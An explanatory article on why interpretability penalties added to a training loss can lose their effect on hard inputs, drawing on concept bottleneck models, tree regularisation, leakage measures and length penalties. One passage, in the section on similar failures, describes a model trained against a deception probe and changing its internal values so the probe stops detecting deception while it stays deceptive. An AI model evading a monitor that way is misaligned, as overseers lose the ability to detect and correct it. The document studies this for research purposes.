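# Why soft interpretability constraints can fail on hard inputs

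## What does it mean for an interpretability constraint to be washed out?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on example data. A procedure called gradient descent then automatically changes the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The trained network may do its job very well, but an engineer can read every parameter and still not know why it gave one answer rather than another. Interpretability research tries to explain why.

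Much of that research examines a network after training has ended. A different approach makes readability part of what training optimises. To the task loss, which measures how well the model does its job (its prediction error, for instance), the engineers add a second cost, the interpretability term, which is low when a chosen part of the model is readable by some stated measure:

total loss = task loss + λ × interpretability term

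The penalty weight λ sets how much the task loss can rise in exchange for a given drop in the interpretability term. At λ = 0, the model trains on the task loss alone. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) described the added term, which it called "interpretability loss", as a popular idea, and it is still used. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a weighted sum of this kind, as does *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which also rescales each extra loss term during training to keep it comparable in size with the classification loss.

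A soft constraint is a requirement enforced only by a penalty in the loss, so the model may violate it wherever doing so reduces the task loss by more than the added penalty. A hard constraint is one that the architecture or training procedure makes impossible to violate. A soft constraint is washed out when its penalty is still in the loss but no longer makes the model interpretable, because violating the constraint gives a lower total loss than satisfying it. This can happen on every input or only on some.

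### Three interpretability terms and their hard versions

The simplest interpretability terms penalize a network for having many active units, meaning units whose value is not zero for a given input, because a reader can follow five active units more easily than five hundred. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) trains an image classifier together with a smaller network, the interpreter. The interpreter reads the classifier's hidden layers, describes the image by two or three dozen learned attributes, and tries to predict the same class from those attributes alone. Its interpretability term includes an L1 penalty, the sum of the attributes' absolute values, so every active attribute adds to the loss. An image can still activate many attributes if that lowers the rest of the loss enough. A hard constraint would instead keep a fixed number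 of attributes for every image, say the five with the largest values, and set the others to zero.

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, penalised a network for not resembling a small decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. They fitted a tree that accurately reproduced the network's predictions on a reference set of inputs. The penalty was the tree's average path length, which is the number of questions an average input passes through before the tree gives its answer. (Fitting a tree gives no gradient, so a small auxiliary network learned to estimate the path length from the main network's parameters.) The hard version uses a decision tree as the model instead of a network. A person can then step through every decision if the tree is small, but in the paper's experiments standalone trees were noticeably less accurate than the penalised networks.

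Wu and colleagues chose to penalise average path length rather than the tree's total number of nodes, because a node count might penalise accurate trees that have short paths for most examples and more involved logic for a few outliers. That is a sensible choice for trees, but it also makes the penalty tolerate exceptions. Suppose one network's tree needs three questions for 95 of 100 inputs and twenty for the other five, an average of 3.85, while a second network's tree needs four questions for every input, an average of 4. The first network gets the lower penalty, although a reader can follow every decision of the second and probably can't follow five decisions of the first. In a later paper, *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, some of the same researchers (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) acknowledge that one tree often cannot predict well across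 all possible inputs, and they use a separate tree for each region of the input space.

Other terms rely on human labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes models that first predict named human concepts and then predict the answer from them. One task was to grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In the soft version, the loss is the error on the grade plus λ times the error on the findings. This becomes an ordinary network as λ goes to zero and the hard version, which the paper calls sequential, as λ goes to infinity. In the hard version, the part that predicts findings trains only on the radiologists' labels, and the part that predicts the grade trains afterwards on its output. Even then, a finding's numerical value can carry information that its name does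 not describe, a problem known as leakage.

A concept loss can make a model much more accurate at predicting the named concepts. On images of poker hands, *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports concept accuracy of 99.914% with the loss and 50.25% for the same architecture without it. How closely the model's concepts match their names depends on the loss's weight, λ, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which uses the same knee data, reports that its results depend heavily on the choice of λ.

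The hard version is less accurate than the soft one on some tasks but not on others. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues' soft and sequential models had the same average error (0.418 on the grading scale), slightly lower than an ordinary network's (0.441). On a second task, identifying 200 bird species, the soft model got 19.9% of photographs wrong, the sequential model 24.3% and the ordinary network 17.5%. Letting the task loss act on the concepts therefore lowered the error on birds by 4.4 percentage points but did not lower it on knees. The soft bird model's average accuracy on the named attributes did not fall, so that average doesn't show what the task loss changed.

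### What a weighted sum leaves unsaid

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, write the problem in two forms. One finds the most accurate model whose interpretability loss stays below a limit ℓ, and the other minimises the model's error plus λ times its interpretability loss. The two are equivalent for convex problems, where the loss surface has a single basin, provided λ is set correctly. Neural network problems are rarely convex, and Bertsimas and colleagues note that the weighted sum can miss some of the best available trade-offs.

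*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε. If a penalty replaces the limit, the problem becomes minimising cos x + c sin x, and no value of c gives that answer. For every c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x = 1 and the limit is violated as much as possible. For every c above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin x is lower than the limit requires and cos x has its worst possible value.

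A penalty weight sets the rate at which training trades compliance against other goals, but it doesn't fix the level of compliance. In one case from Ramirez and colleagues, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and finding an acceptable coefficient took seven full training runs. They object to using penalties for requirements that nobody meant to trade away, because lowering a coefficient relaxes the requirement and looks like routine tuning. They don't object to penalties in general, and a penalty may be the right tool when readability is a preference to weigh against others.

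A hard constraint can also allow exceptions if it limits only an average. A strict rule that the average path length must not exceed 4 would still allow the network with five impenetrable decisions in the example above. To rule out such exceptions, the limit must apply to each input.

### An X-ray classifier with two routes

Suppose a hospital uses a knee grader like the one Koh and colleagues built, but with a second path that runs from the image to the grade and skips the named findings. Koh and colleagues call such a connection a side channel, and point out that a user can no longer change one concept (here, a finding) and see its effect in isolation. The interpretability term penalizes errors in the findings and the size of the second path's contribution. The path through the findings is the readable route. The second path is a bypass, which means any path by which information reaches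 the output without the readable part describing it.

On a clear case, with large spurs and an obviously narrow joint, the findings are enough to determine the grade. The second path can't improve on them, so the penalty keeps its contribution near zero. On an unclear case, every finding is borderline, but some bone texture that no finding names predicts the grade. Using it reduces the grading error by more than the penalty adds. The model therefore grades clear cases from the findings and unclear ones largely from unnamed image features, but the explanation shows a doctor the same ten findings in both cases.

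The example is invented. The bottleneck models in the 2020 paper had no second path, and in the knee task the researchers found little trade-off between predicting the grade accurately and predicting the findings accurately.

An input is hard, or "unclear", if it needs more computation or information to get right. The measure of hardness has to be independent of the model under test, such as how much radiologists disagree. If the model's own confidence defined hardness, a knee image might count as hard only because the model had not used the interpretable route for it.

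An interpretability constraint can be washed out uniformly or selectively. In uniform washing out, the interpretability term has little effect on any input. For example, λ may be so small that the grader relies on bone texture for every knee. Engineers who check should catch this, because almost any sample of cases will show it. In selective washing out, the term works on easy inputs but fails on hard ones. If nine knees in ten are clear, the term will appear to work both on average and in a spot check of typical patients.

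When a constraint is washed out only on hard inputs, the explanation fails where people presumably want it most, which is a fairly safe assumption. Koh and colleagues open their paper with a radiologist who asks whether the model judged the joint space too narrow, and Wu and colleagues want clinicians to check a prediction's intermediate steps against their own knowledge. A doctor has little use for either when a bone spur is plain to see. Selective washing out also leads to misplaced trust. Someone who has checked the model's findings on a run of clear cases has good reason to believe them, and will tend to keep believing them on a hard case where they did not produce the grade.

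### Two failures that look similar

An interpretability constraint can be washed out only if training included one. Sometimes a team trains a large model for accuracy alone and afterwards fits a simple one, such as a short decision tree, to imitate it. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that the imitation can be almost as accurate as the original and still behave very differently on some inputs. Those may well be the hard inputs, but no constraint was washed out, because nothing in training tied the large model's computation to the explanation.

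The other related case is training against a detector. *In highly contingent defense of interpretability in the loop*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes training in which an interpretability tool's output contributes to the loss. The tool might be a probe, a small classifier that looks for signs of deception in the model's internal values. Training can then lower the loss by changing those values until the probe no longer detects the deception, even though the model is still deceptive. Researchers disagree about whether anyone should train on such signals.

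A constraint can be washed out without a detector being involved, even when the measure of readability works perfectly. In the X-ray model, the penalty on the second path is correctly high for unclear knees, but that path still gives a lower total loss. The model also doesn't need any intent to hide something. Another Alignment Forum post, *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, says of added loss terms in general that "gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance", which is enough to wash out a constraint. Washing out is not always clearly separate from the detector case, since a model may also find a bypass that the interpretability term does not measure, and then the penalty stays low too.

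### Three claims that need separate evidence

Anyone who reports selective washing out is claiming that a bypass exists, that the model uses it more on harder inputs, and that the interpretability term caused the model to treat easy and hard inputs differently.

The existence of a bypass is the easiest to establish, by holding the ten findings fixed, changing the image, and checking whether the grade changes. Showing that the bypass grows with difficulty requires ranking the inputs by difficulty independently and measuring the bypass at each level. Establishing causation requires training the same architecture at several values of λ, including zero. It also requires ruling out a serious rival explanation, that the ten findings may not contain enough information to grade an unclear knee. In that case, any model that graded such knees well would have to use other information, with or without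 a penalty.

Parekh and colleagues' experiments support these claims to different degrees. On QuickDraw, a set of quick hand-drawn sketches, their interpreter chose the same class as the classifier for about 91% of drawings. On 141 test drawings (0.7%), the classifier was right but the true class was not among the interpreter's top three. Three of the drawings that only the classifier got right were "apples" that look nothing like apples and were, by a statistical measure of centrality, at the margin of the 8,000 apples in the training set. The classifier had learned to recognise such drawings in a way the interpreter could not explain. This is good evidence of a bypass, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that complete faithfulness "cannot be guaranteed" because the two networks differ in their final part. The evidence about difficulty is only suggestive, because three apples are very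 few and an odd drawing is not necessarily a hard one. The evidence about cause is weakest. Agreement between interpreter and classifier fell from 90.8% to 82.9% when they raised the weight on the L1 penalty from 3 to 5, so the strength of the penalty matters, but those figures are averages over all drawings and don't show whether the odd ones account for the fall.

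## Why does a weighted loss give up readability on hard inputs?

Training minimises an average over many inputs, so a model can reach a low loss while doing something expensive on a few of them. To see which few, take one input x and compare two ways of computing its answer: through the readable route alone, or with help from a bypass. Let g(x) be the task loss that the bypass saves on x, and r(x) the amount it adds to the interpretability term. The bypass changes the total loss on x by λr(x) − g(x), so it lowers the total whenever

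g(x) > λr(x)

If the model can use the bypass on some inputs and not on others, the average total loss is lowest when its use of the bypass follows this rule on each input separately. The penalty weight λ is the same for every input, but g(x) can vary enormously.

In a hypothetical example, 90% of inputs are easy, with g = 0.02, and 10% are hard, with g = 1.5. Using the bypass always adds r = 1, and λ = 0.1. Task loss is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Reducing the loss by 1.5 nats multiplies the probability that the model gives to the correct answer by about 4.5, for instance from 20% to 90%. Reducing it by 0.02 nats multiplies that probability by only about 1.02, for instance from 97% to about 99%.

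Using the bypass adds a readability penalty of 0.1 to the loss. On an easy input, the bypass lowers the task loss by only 0.02, so the model stays readable. On a hard input, it lowers the task loss by 1.5, so the model uses the bypass every time. Average readability is 90%, but the average doesn't show that the other 10% contains every hard input.

| Penalty weight λ | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | Average readability | Mean task loss above the unpenalised model |
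|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.02 | bypass | bypass | 0% | 0 |
| 0.02 to 1.5 | readable | bypass | 90% | 0.018 nats |
| above 1.5 | readable | readable | 100% | 0.168 nats |

Keeping the hard inputs readable requires a λ above 1.5, fifteen times the original value, and adds 0.15 nats to the mean task loss. Gaining the first 90 percentage points of readability adds only 0.018 nats. A team watching accuracy and average readability would have good reason to stop there. It might test that choice by tripling λ to 0.3, see no change, and conclude that the result is robust.

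### A strict limit on the average has the same result

Suppose the team replaces the penalty with a rule that the model may use the bypass on at most 10% of inputs. This is the limit form that Bertsimas and colleagues describe, applied to an average. Under this rule, the task loss is lowest when the model uses the bypass on the inputs with the highest g(x)/r(x). Using the bypass lowers the task loss by 1.5 nats on a hard input and 0.02 on an easy one, so the model uses it on all the hard inputs and is the same as at λ = 0.1. With a limit of 5%, the model would still use the bypass on half the hard inputs, and every easy input would be readable.

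The two forms agree because a limit has a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which task loss would fall if the limit were loosened. *Priors in Time* (2025) works this out for sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a language model's internal values as a combination of a few active units, in the hope that each unit has a recognisable meaning. A limit on each sample's active units gives each sample its own multiplier, while a limit on the average over a batch gives all its samples the same multiplier, which serves as λ. Tuning the multiplier automatically doesn't change this. The method that Ramirez and colleagues use as their illustration raises the multiplier while the model violates a limit and lowers it when there is slack, but if the limit is on an average, all inputs still share one multiplier.

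*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) shows that limiting the average number of active units can leave large differences between samples. An existing design keeps the k most active units for every sample. BatchTopK instead keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n samples, which fixes the average but lets the count vary from sample to sample. Some samples ended up with a single active unit and others with more than 80. One cluster of samples with low counts came from the marker that opens a text, where the language model's internal values contain little information.

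Bussmann and colleagues wanted the count to vary between samples because this reproduced the language model's values more accurately than a fixed count did. But a sample with 80 active units is no easier to read because other samples have only one. The experiment only partly matches the argument here. The allowance goes to the largest activations, which are not necessarily where it reduces the loss most, and the opening marker is the paper's only example of a link between a sample's complexity and its count. The researchers also did not directly assess whether people could interpret the units.

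### The penalty may grow with difficulty too

The example gave every input the same r. If a bypass on hard inputs had r = 20 instead, it would add a penalty of 2 nats at λ = 0.1 and reduce the task loss by only 1.5. The model would stay readable on the hard inputs and get more of them wrong. Whether a bypass lowers the total loss depends on the ratio of g(x) to r(x), so a large g(x) is not enough to predict one.

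Length penalties are a real example of this. Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, and some developers subtract a length penalty from the training reward to save computation. This goal has nothing to do with readability, but the trade-off has the same form, and hard questions usually need longer reasoning. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) argues that a single fixed penalty coefficient is often too lenient on easy problems, while on hard ones the penalty can dominate the reward for a long, correct chain, so training shortens reasoning the model needs.

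Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *PACE* that under a uniform length penalty, accuracy on simple mathematics problems from MATH500 stayed high during training, while accuracy on hard ones dropped sharply. They labelled a problem simple if the model's success rate over 32 attempts was above 75%, and hard otherwise. This split depends on the model's own success rate, so it is not an independent measure of difficulty. Across whole benchmarks, the losses also did not consistently rise with difficulty. Efficient-R, an earlier method with a uniform penalty, lost 5.3 percentage points on the 2025 AIME competition problems but only 0.8 on the 2024 ones, and it lost 4.3 on the school word problems in GSM8K. So a penalty that grows with difficulty can outweigh accuracy on hard inputs, but these results don't show that it reliably does.

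Feng and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the penalty by a factor that is close to one for questions the model nearly always solves and falls to zero for questions it never solves. Together with a second change that protects the first steps of the reasoning, this cut the output of a 7-billion-parameter model by 55.7%, with an average accuracy of 69.5% on four benchmarks, against 68.9% for the original model. This is a sensible way to save computation, but the same factor on an interpretability term would build selective washing out into the loss, because the term would fall to zero on questions the model never solves.

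### Linear and squared penalties

So far the bypass has been either on or off. Now let b, between 0 and 1, be how much the model uses it, and suppose the gain is proportional to b, so that partial use reduces the loss by gb. A linear penalty (with r = 1 again) adds λb. The net change in loss, (λ − g)b, is linear in b, so the loss is lowest at b = 0 (no use) if g is below λ and at b = 1 (full use) if g is above λ.

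A squared penalty adds λb² instead. The net change is λb² − gb, and setting its derivative to zero gives

b = g/(2λ), with a maximum of 1

At λ = 0.1, the formula gives a bypass use of 0.1 on easy inputs and 7.5 on hard inputs. Use can't exceed 1, so the model uses the bypass fully on hard inputs. Average use rises from 10% under the linear penalty to 19%, and the hard inputs are no more readable.

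The squared penalty allows some use of the bypass on every input because it barely penalizes small amounts. The added penalty per unit of extra use is 2λb, which is zero at b = 0 and, with λ = 0.1, only 0.2 at full use, far below the 1.5 that a hard input gains. The advantage of the squared form is that it responds gradually to λ. Hard inputs use the bypass fully until λ reaches 0.75, after which their use declines smoothly, to 0.1 at λ = 7.5, without ever reaching zero. The linear form therefore suits engineers who want the bypass completely off on some inputs, while the squared form suits those who want a smooth adjustment, but under both, hard inputs use the bypass most.

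### The same conflict in the gradients

Gradient descent updates a model in small steps, without comparing finished models. Under the linear penalty, slightly increasing b changes the loss at a rate of λ − g. This rate is +0.08 on an easy input, so training reduces b there, and −1.4 on a hard input, so training increases it. The penalty contributes the same λ in both cases, so the difference comes from the task loss.

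On easy inputs, the penalty soon has little left to change. Under the linear form, b reaches its minimum of zero. Under the squared form, the penalty's gradient, 2λb, shrinks along with b. On hard inputs, the penalty keeps pushing b down, but the task loss pushes it up fifteen times as strongly.

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) gives a gradient of this kind for a network that learns how many steps of computation to use on each element of a sequence. The loss was the task loss plus a coefficient τ times the computation. In the gradient for the unit that determines when to stop, one part comes from the task and varies with the input, and the other is the constant τ. When predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time, the network used more steps on characters that were harder to predict, such as those after the ends of words and sentences. This supports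 only the claim that a constant penalty rate allows more of the penalised quantity on hard inputs, because extra steps are not a bypass and the penalty did not measure readability. The extra computation did not improve predictions on that text by much.

### Why sweeping λ can produce a jump

Engineers usually choose λ with a sweep, training a separate model at each of several values. Under the threshold rule, an input switches to the readable route when λ passes g(x)/r(x), so readability rises gradually during the sweep if these ratios are spread out and jumps if they cluster. In the example, it jumps from 0% to 90% at λ = 0.02, then stays there until it jumps to 100% at λ = 1.5, a value 75 times larger. No λ reliably gives 95%, because at λ = 1.5 every mixture of bypassed and readable hard inputs has the same total loss.

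A jump can also come from the shape of the trade-off, seen by plotting task loss against bypass use for the best available models. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed weighted sum can reach only the points where this curve touches its convex envelope, which is like a string pulled tight beneath it. The weighted sum therefore skips any part where the curve bulges upwards. A bulge appears if a bypass is useless until it is complete. For example, if half a bypass saves nothing on a hard input and a whole one saves 1.5 nats, even a squared penalty goes straight from full use to none as λ passes 1.5.

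One experiment by Ramirez and colleagues shows how abruptly a model's behavior can change as the coefficient increases. They wanted a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class was at least 70%, and they tried 20 coefficients across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. The closest model that met the requirement was 74% accurate, while a method that enforced the 70% limit directly reached 84% accuracy. They acknowledge that a finer sweep might have hit the target, so the average rose steeply but may not have skipped the values in between.

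*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2021) reports similar behaviour in penalties meant to simplify a network. On two sets of small images, ordinary penalties on parameter size had little effect until they reached a critical strength, at which the network's accuracy fell to chance. On tabular data, with a penalty on the number of nodes in a decision tree that imitates the network, models went from complex and accurate to simple and inaccurate, with few in between. A team that sweeps λ and finds such an abrupt change will probably choose a value just before it, where the hard inputs may still be unreadable.

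### What the argument assumes

The threshold rule applies only if the model can bypass the readable part. If the architecture closes every path around it, the model gives a worse answer on hard inputs that the readable part can't handle. This raises the task loss, as it did in the stricter version of the bird classifier in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. However, leakage makes it difficult to close every path.

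The bypass must also help more on hard inputs. We can expect this because the loss on an input can't fall below zero, so a bypass can't reduce it by more than the readable route's loss. When the readable route already gives the right answer a probability of 97%, a bypass can reduce the loss by at most 0.03 nats. The readable route's loss is higher on hard inputs, so a bypass could reduce it more, but it doesn't always. If an X-ray is so blurred that no feature of it predicts the grade, the bypass does as badly as the readable route, so g(x) is about zero and the model stays readable. The model risks losing readability on inputs that contain useful information the readable part leaves out.

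If g(x) and r(x) were the same for all inputs, the model would use the bypass on all of them or on none. If the bypass helped mainly on easy inputs, those inputs would lose readability instead. When the bypass gives worse answers than the readable route, g(x) is negative, and the loss does not favor the bypass even at λ = 0. This may be the case on tasks where writing out the steps works better.

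The least obvious assumption is that a network can treat inputs differently even though it uses the same parameters for all of them. This is possible because a unit's value depends on the input, so a unit that is active on one input may be zero on another. *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024) makes this mechanism explicit in a language model. A small router, trained with the rest of the model, scores every token (a word or piece of a word). Only a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens go through a layer's main computation, and the rest skip it.

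When a network can't distinguish the inputs in a group, the rule applies to the group's average g and r. If the network in the example couldn't tell hard inputs from easy ones, it would act on the average gain, which is 0.168 nats. It would then use the bypass on every input at λ = 0.1, which is uniform washing out, and on none at λ = 0.2. Being able to recognise hard inputs therefore keeps the easy ones readable at λ = 0.1, but makes the hard ones unreadable at λ = 0.2.

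Finally, the rule describes the solution with the lowest total loss, and training may not find it. A useful bypass does not make the model less readable if gradient descent never reaches it.

### Tree regularisation as an experiment on averaging

The penalty on a decision tree's average path length, from the previous section, is a partial test of the argument. The network is readable where a short tree reproduces its decisions. It has no separate second path, so the counterpart of a bypass is a long, complicated set of questions in the tree. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an average over all inputs may let some regions of the input space stay complex as long as most are simple. Their regional version uses a separate tree for each region, with regions that a user would recognise, such as surgical and non-surgical patients.

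They first tried adding up the regions' average path lengths. When the regions contain equal numbers of inputs, this is essentially the original penalty on a tree that first splits inputs by region. They tested it on an artificial task with two regions, one with a simple boundary between the classes and one with a more complex boundary. In both runs they show, every point in one region got the same label. An earlier paper by Wu and colleagues presents the summed penalty under the heading "A Failed Attempt" and explains that training can minimise the sum by oversimplifying small or simple regions while others stay complex.

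When the penalty is a sum over regions, removing a question lowers it by the same amount in any region, so training removes questions where accuracy drops least. As under the threshold rule, the complex region stays complex, but the simple region may also lose the few questions it needed.

The alternative was to penalise only the region with the longest average path, so that simplifying an already simple region would not lower the penalty. On the same artificial task, both regions ended with simple boundaries that still separated the classes. But training on benchmark data took about 900 passes through the examples, nine times as many as with other penalties. Wu and colleagues suspect that the penalty alternated between two regions, with one growing more complex while the other was penalised. A smooth approximation to the maximum that gave every region some weight brought back the problem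 with the sum. They adopted sparsemax, which puts weight only on the few most complex regions, and it trained about as fast as the other penalties.

Wu and colleagues report that this regional penalty achieved the highest test accuracy on all four benchmark datasets, each with five regions. Training with it also produced many accurate models with short paths, while training with the single-tree penalty produced few.

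The artificial task is better evidence about cause because the two penalties differed only in how they combined the regions. But the task is very small, and a region with a complicated boundary is not quite the same as a set of hard inputs. The regional penalty also still averages path length within each region, so a few inputs can keep long paths unless a limit applies to every input.

Even with the regional penalty, the trees agreed with their networks on only about 89% of examples, averaged over six datasets. Wu and colleagues explain that the network is simple in most cases but "can take advantage of deep nonlinearity with difficult examples", which they consider a strength. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not check whether the disagreements fell on difficult examples. A user can run both the tree and the network on a patient. If the two disagree, the explanation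 might apply to that patient, and the user can take more care.

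## How can a model pass an interpretability term and still use other information?

Using a bypass sometimes barely raises the interpretability term, contrary to what the threshold rule assumes. If the term only measures whether the readable part gets the named concepts right, the readable part can also carry other information with almost no increase in the term. The explanation then looks correct, but the answer partly depends on something the explanation leaves out. Concept bottleneck models are the best-studied case.

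### How a concept bottleneck model works

In the models of Koh and colleagues, a concept predictor estimates the values of named concepts from an image, and a final predictor computes the answer from those values alone. At test time, a person can correct a wrong concept value, and the final predictor then recomputes the answer.

Sequential training, the hard version, freezes the concept predictor before training the final predictor on its output. Joint training, the soft version, lets the task loss change the concept values too. Independent training uses the human concept labels as targets for the concept predictor and as inputs for the final predictor, so the final predictor receives the concept predictor's imperfect output only after training.

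Joint training had little effect on concept accuracy. On the knee X-rays, the joint model's average error on the findings was 0.543, against 0.527 for the sequential model. On the birds, it got 3.1% of the attributes wrong, against 3.4%. Koh and colleagues reported no trade-off between concept accuracy and task accuracy, although their plot for the birds shows some, since models with a low λ made fewer mistakes about the species.

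Two features of the experiments favoured this result. The researchers chose the λ (1 for knees and 0.01 for birds) that gave the most accurate answers while concept accuracy stayed high. The concepts also covered their tasks unusually well. For the knees, radiologists use the ten findings to assign the grade. For the birds, the researchers cleaned up noisy labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having them. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that each species therefore has its own profile, and the full list of attributes describes the species completely. The result is much weaker evidence about tasks where the named concepts leave out relevant information.

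### What a value of 0.83 can carry

Suppose a bird model gives "hooked beak" a score of 0.83 for one photograph and 0.91 for another. Both scores count as correct if the beak is hooked. But the final predictor receives the scores themselves, which makes leakage possible. The predictor can learn to treat 0.83 as a sign of one species and 0.91 as a sign of another, even though the difference may have nothing to do with beaks.

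Joint training rewards a model for shading its concept values to carry other useful information. For a yes-or-no concept, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Lowering p from 0.91 to 0.83 raises this loss from 0.094 to 0.186 nats, an increase of 0.092. With the λ of 0.01 that worked best on the birds, the weighted concept loss rises by only about 0.0009 nats. In the threshold rule, r(x) is therefore tiny, and shading lowers the total loss if it reduces the task loss by even a thousandth of a nat. At λ = 1, the increase is still only 0.09 nats, and a model with 112 attributes has 112 values it can shade.

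A model can predict every concept correctly and still use other information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares two jointly trained models on images of simple three-dimensional shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both got 100% of the concepts and answers right. The researchers then replaced every predicted concept value with the true one. The yes-or-no readings were already correct, so this changed only the decimals. The model with λ = 0.1 still did as well as a final predictor trained on the true labels. The model with λ = 0.01 fell 67 percentage points short of that predictor, so it must have been using the decimals.

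### The odd-or-even experiment

If joint training rewards leakage, an obvious remedy is to train the concepts without the task loss, as sequential training does. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this is enough to prevent leakage.

The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The training and test images had equal numbers of odd and even digits but no fours or fives, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image. Those labels contain no information about whether a digit is odd or even, and a classifier that used only them should be right half the time.

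Researchers trained a concept predictor on the concept labels alone, froze it, and trained a second network to predict odd or even from the predictor's two probabilities. The second network was right on 69% of test images.

The probability that an image is a four depends on how far the image lies from the network's boundary around fours, so two images that are clearly not fours can still get different probabilities. These values preserve part of the geometric layout of the images. The output for "four" correlated at −0.72 with the single direction along which the images varied most, and a classifier that used only this direction distinguished odd from even digits with 86% accuracy.

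Concepts can carry information about the answer even when they mean nothing. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of possible images at random and labeled everything on one side of each division "yes". With 100 such concepts, the predicted probabilities gave 92.4% accuracy at telling odd from even, while the true yes-or-no labels gave 78.3%. A long enough list of yes-or-no values can evidently carry a lot of information too.

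*GlanceNets* (2022) describes a variant of the digit test in which the concept predictor does train on fours and fives, but without the odd-or-even task. A classifier then has to use the two concept values to tell odd from even among the other eight digits. Any accuracy above 50% again counts as leakage.

The 69% result is good evidence that a bypass exists. It can't result from a trade-off between the task loss and the interpretability term, because nothing in training rewarded the concept predictor for separating odd from even digits. It also doesn't show whether difficulty matters, because it is an average over all the digits and nobody ranked them by difficulty.

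### Measuring leakage

In this literature a soft concept is a probability such as 0.83 and a hard concept is a plain yes or no. (Neither has anything to do with soft and hard constraints.) Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information that the soft concepts ĉ give about the answer y once the hard concepts c are known:

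leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the answer given the hard concepts, and H(y | ĉ, c) is the uncertainty left once the soft values are also known. In the digit experiment, the hard concepts never help predict the answer, so H(y | c) is one bit (0.69 nats), the same as for a fair coin toss. An accuracy of 69% implies leakage of at least 0.11 bits.

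*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates the same quantity by training one classifier on the hard concepts and another on both kinds, then taking the difference between their average losses. On artificial data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimates fell as the true amount fell in nearly all settings. Some estimates on small datasets were negative, which the true quantity cannot be.

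Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows what the definition implies for single inputs. Each input came from three independent random numbers, and the answer was yes if at least two of them were positive. The named concepts covered the signs of only the first two. If those signs agree, the answer is settled. If they differ, it depends entirely on the third number, and the named concepts are no better than a coin toss. Half the inputs are of each kind, so the true labels allow at most 75% accuracy, which is what a network trained on them reached. (The paper puts the ceiling at about 83%, which looks like a slip.)

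The jointly trained model scored above 90% at every λ up to 0.1. Even if it got all the settled inputs right, it must have been right on at least 80% of the unsettled ones. The extra information therefore changed the answer mainly where the named concepts ran out. It may have been present everywhere, however. Across all inputs, each of the two concept values predicted the sign of the third number fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC is a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1.)

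When the hard concepts determine the answer, the remaining uncertainty H(y | c) is zero, so measured leakage is also zero, no matter how unusual the soft values are. The definition of leakage therefore builds in some link between leakage and inputs whose answers the concepts don't determine.

### What makes leakage grow

Parisini and colleagues use a different score, which compares how much each concept's predicted value reveals about the answer with how much its true label reveals. A second score makes the same comparison for what concepts reveal about each other. Both scores fell as λ rose, but neither reached zero. Each kind of model had a minimum level of leakage, and above a λ of about 10 the models either learned the task badly or leaked more again.

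Ragkousis and Parbhoo report accuracies that show the same trade-off. In their digit task, they described each digit by six measurements, such as thickness and slant, each sorted into small, medium or large. In their bird task, they kept only 45 of the 112 attributes.

| Training | Digits: answers right | Digits: concepts right | Birds: answers right | Birds: concepts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
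| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 98.2% | 83.4% | 72.3% | 94.2% |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 95.0% | 87.9% | 69.4% | 94.8% |
| Joint, λ = 100 | 56.1% | 90.6% | 64.1% | 95.0% |
| Hard concepts only | 46.3% | 89.9% | 56.1% | 94.8% |

On the digits, the leaky model at λ = 0.1 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as the hard model, but its concept accuracy dropped noticeably. On the birds, lowering λ from 100 to 0.1 raised species accuracy by 8 percentage points and lowered attribute accuracy by less than one, so an engineer who watched only concept accuracy would have had little reason to worry.

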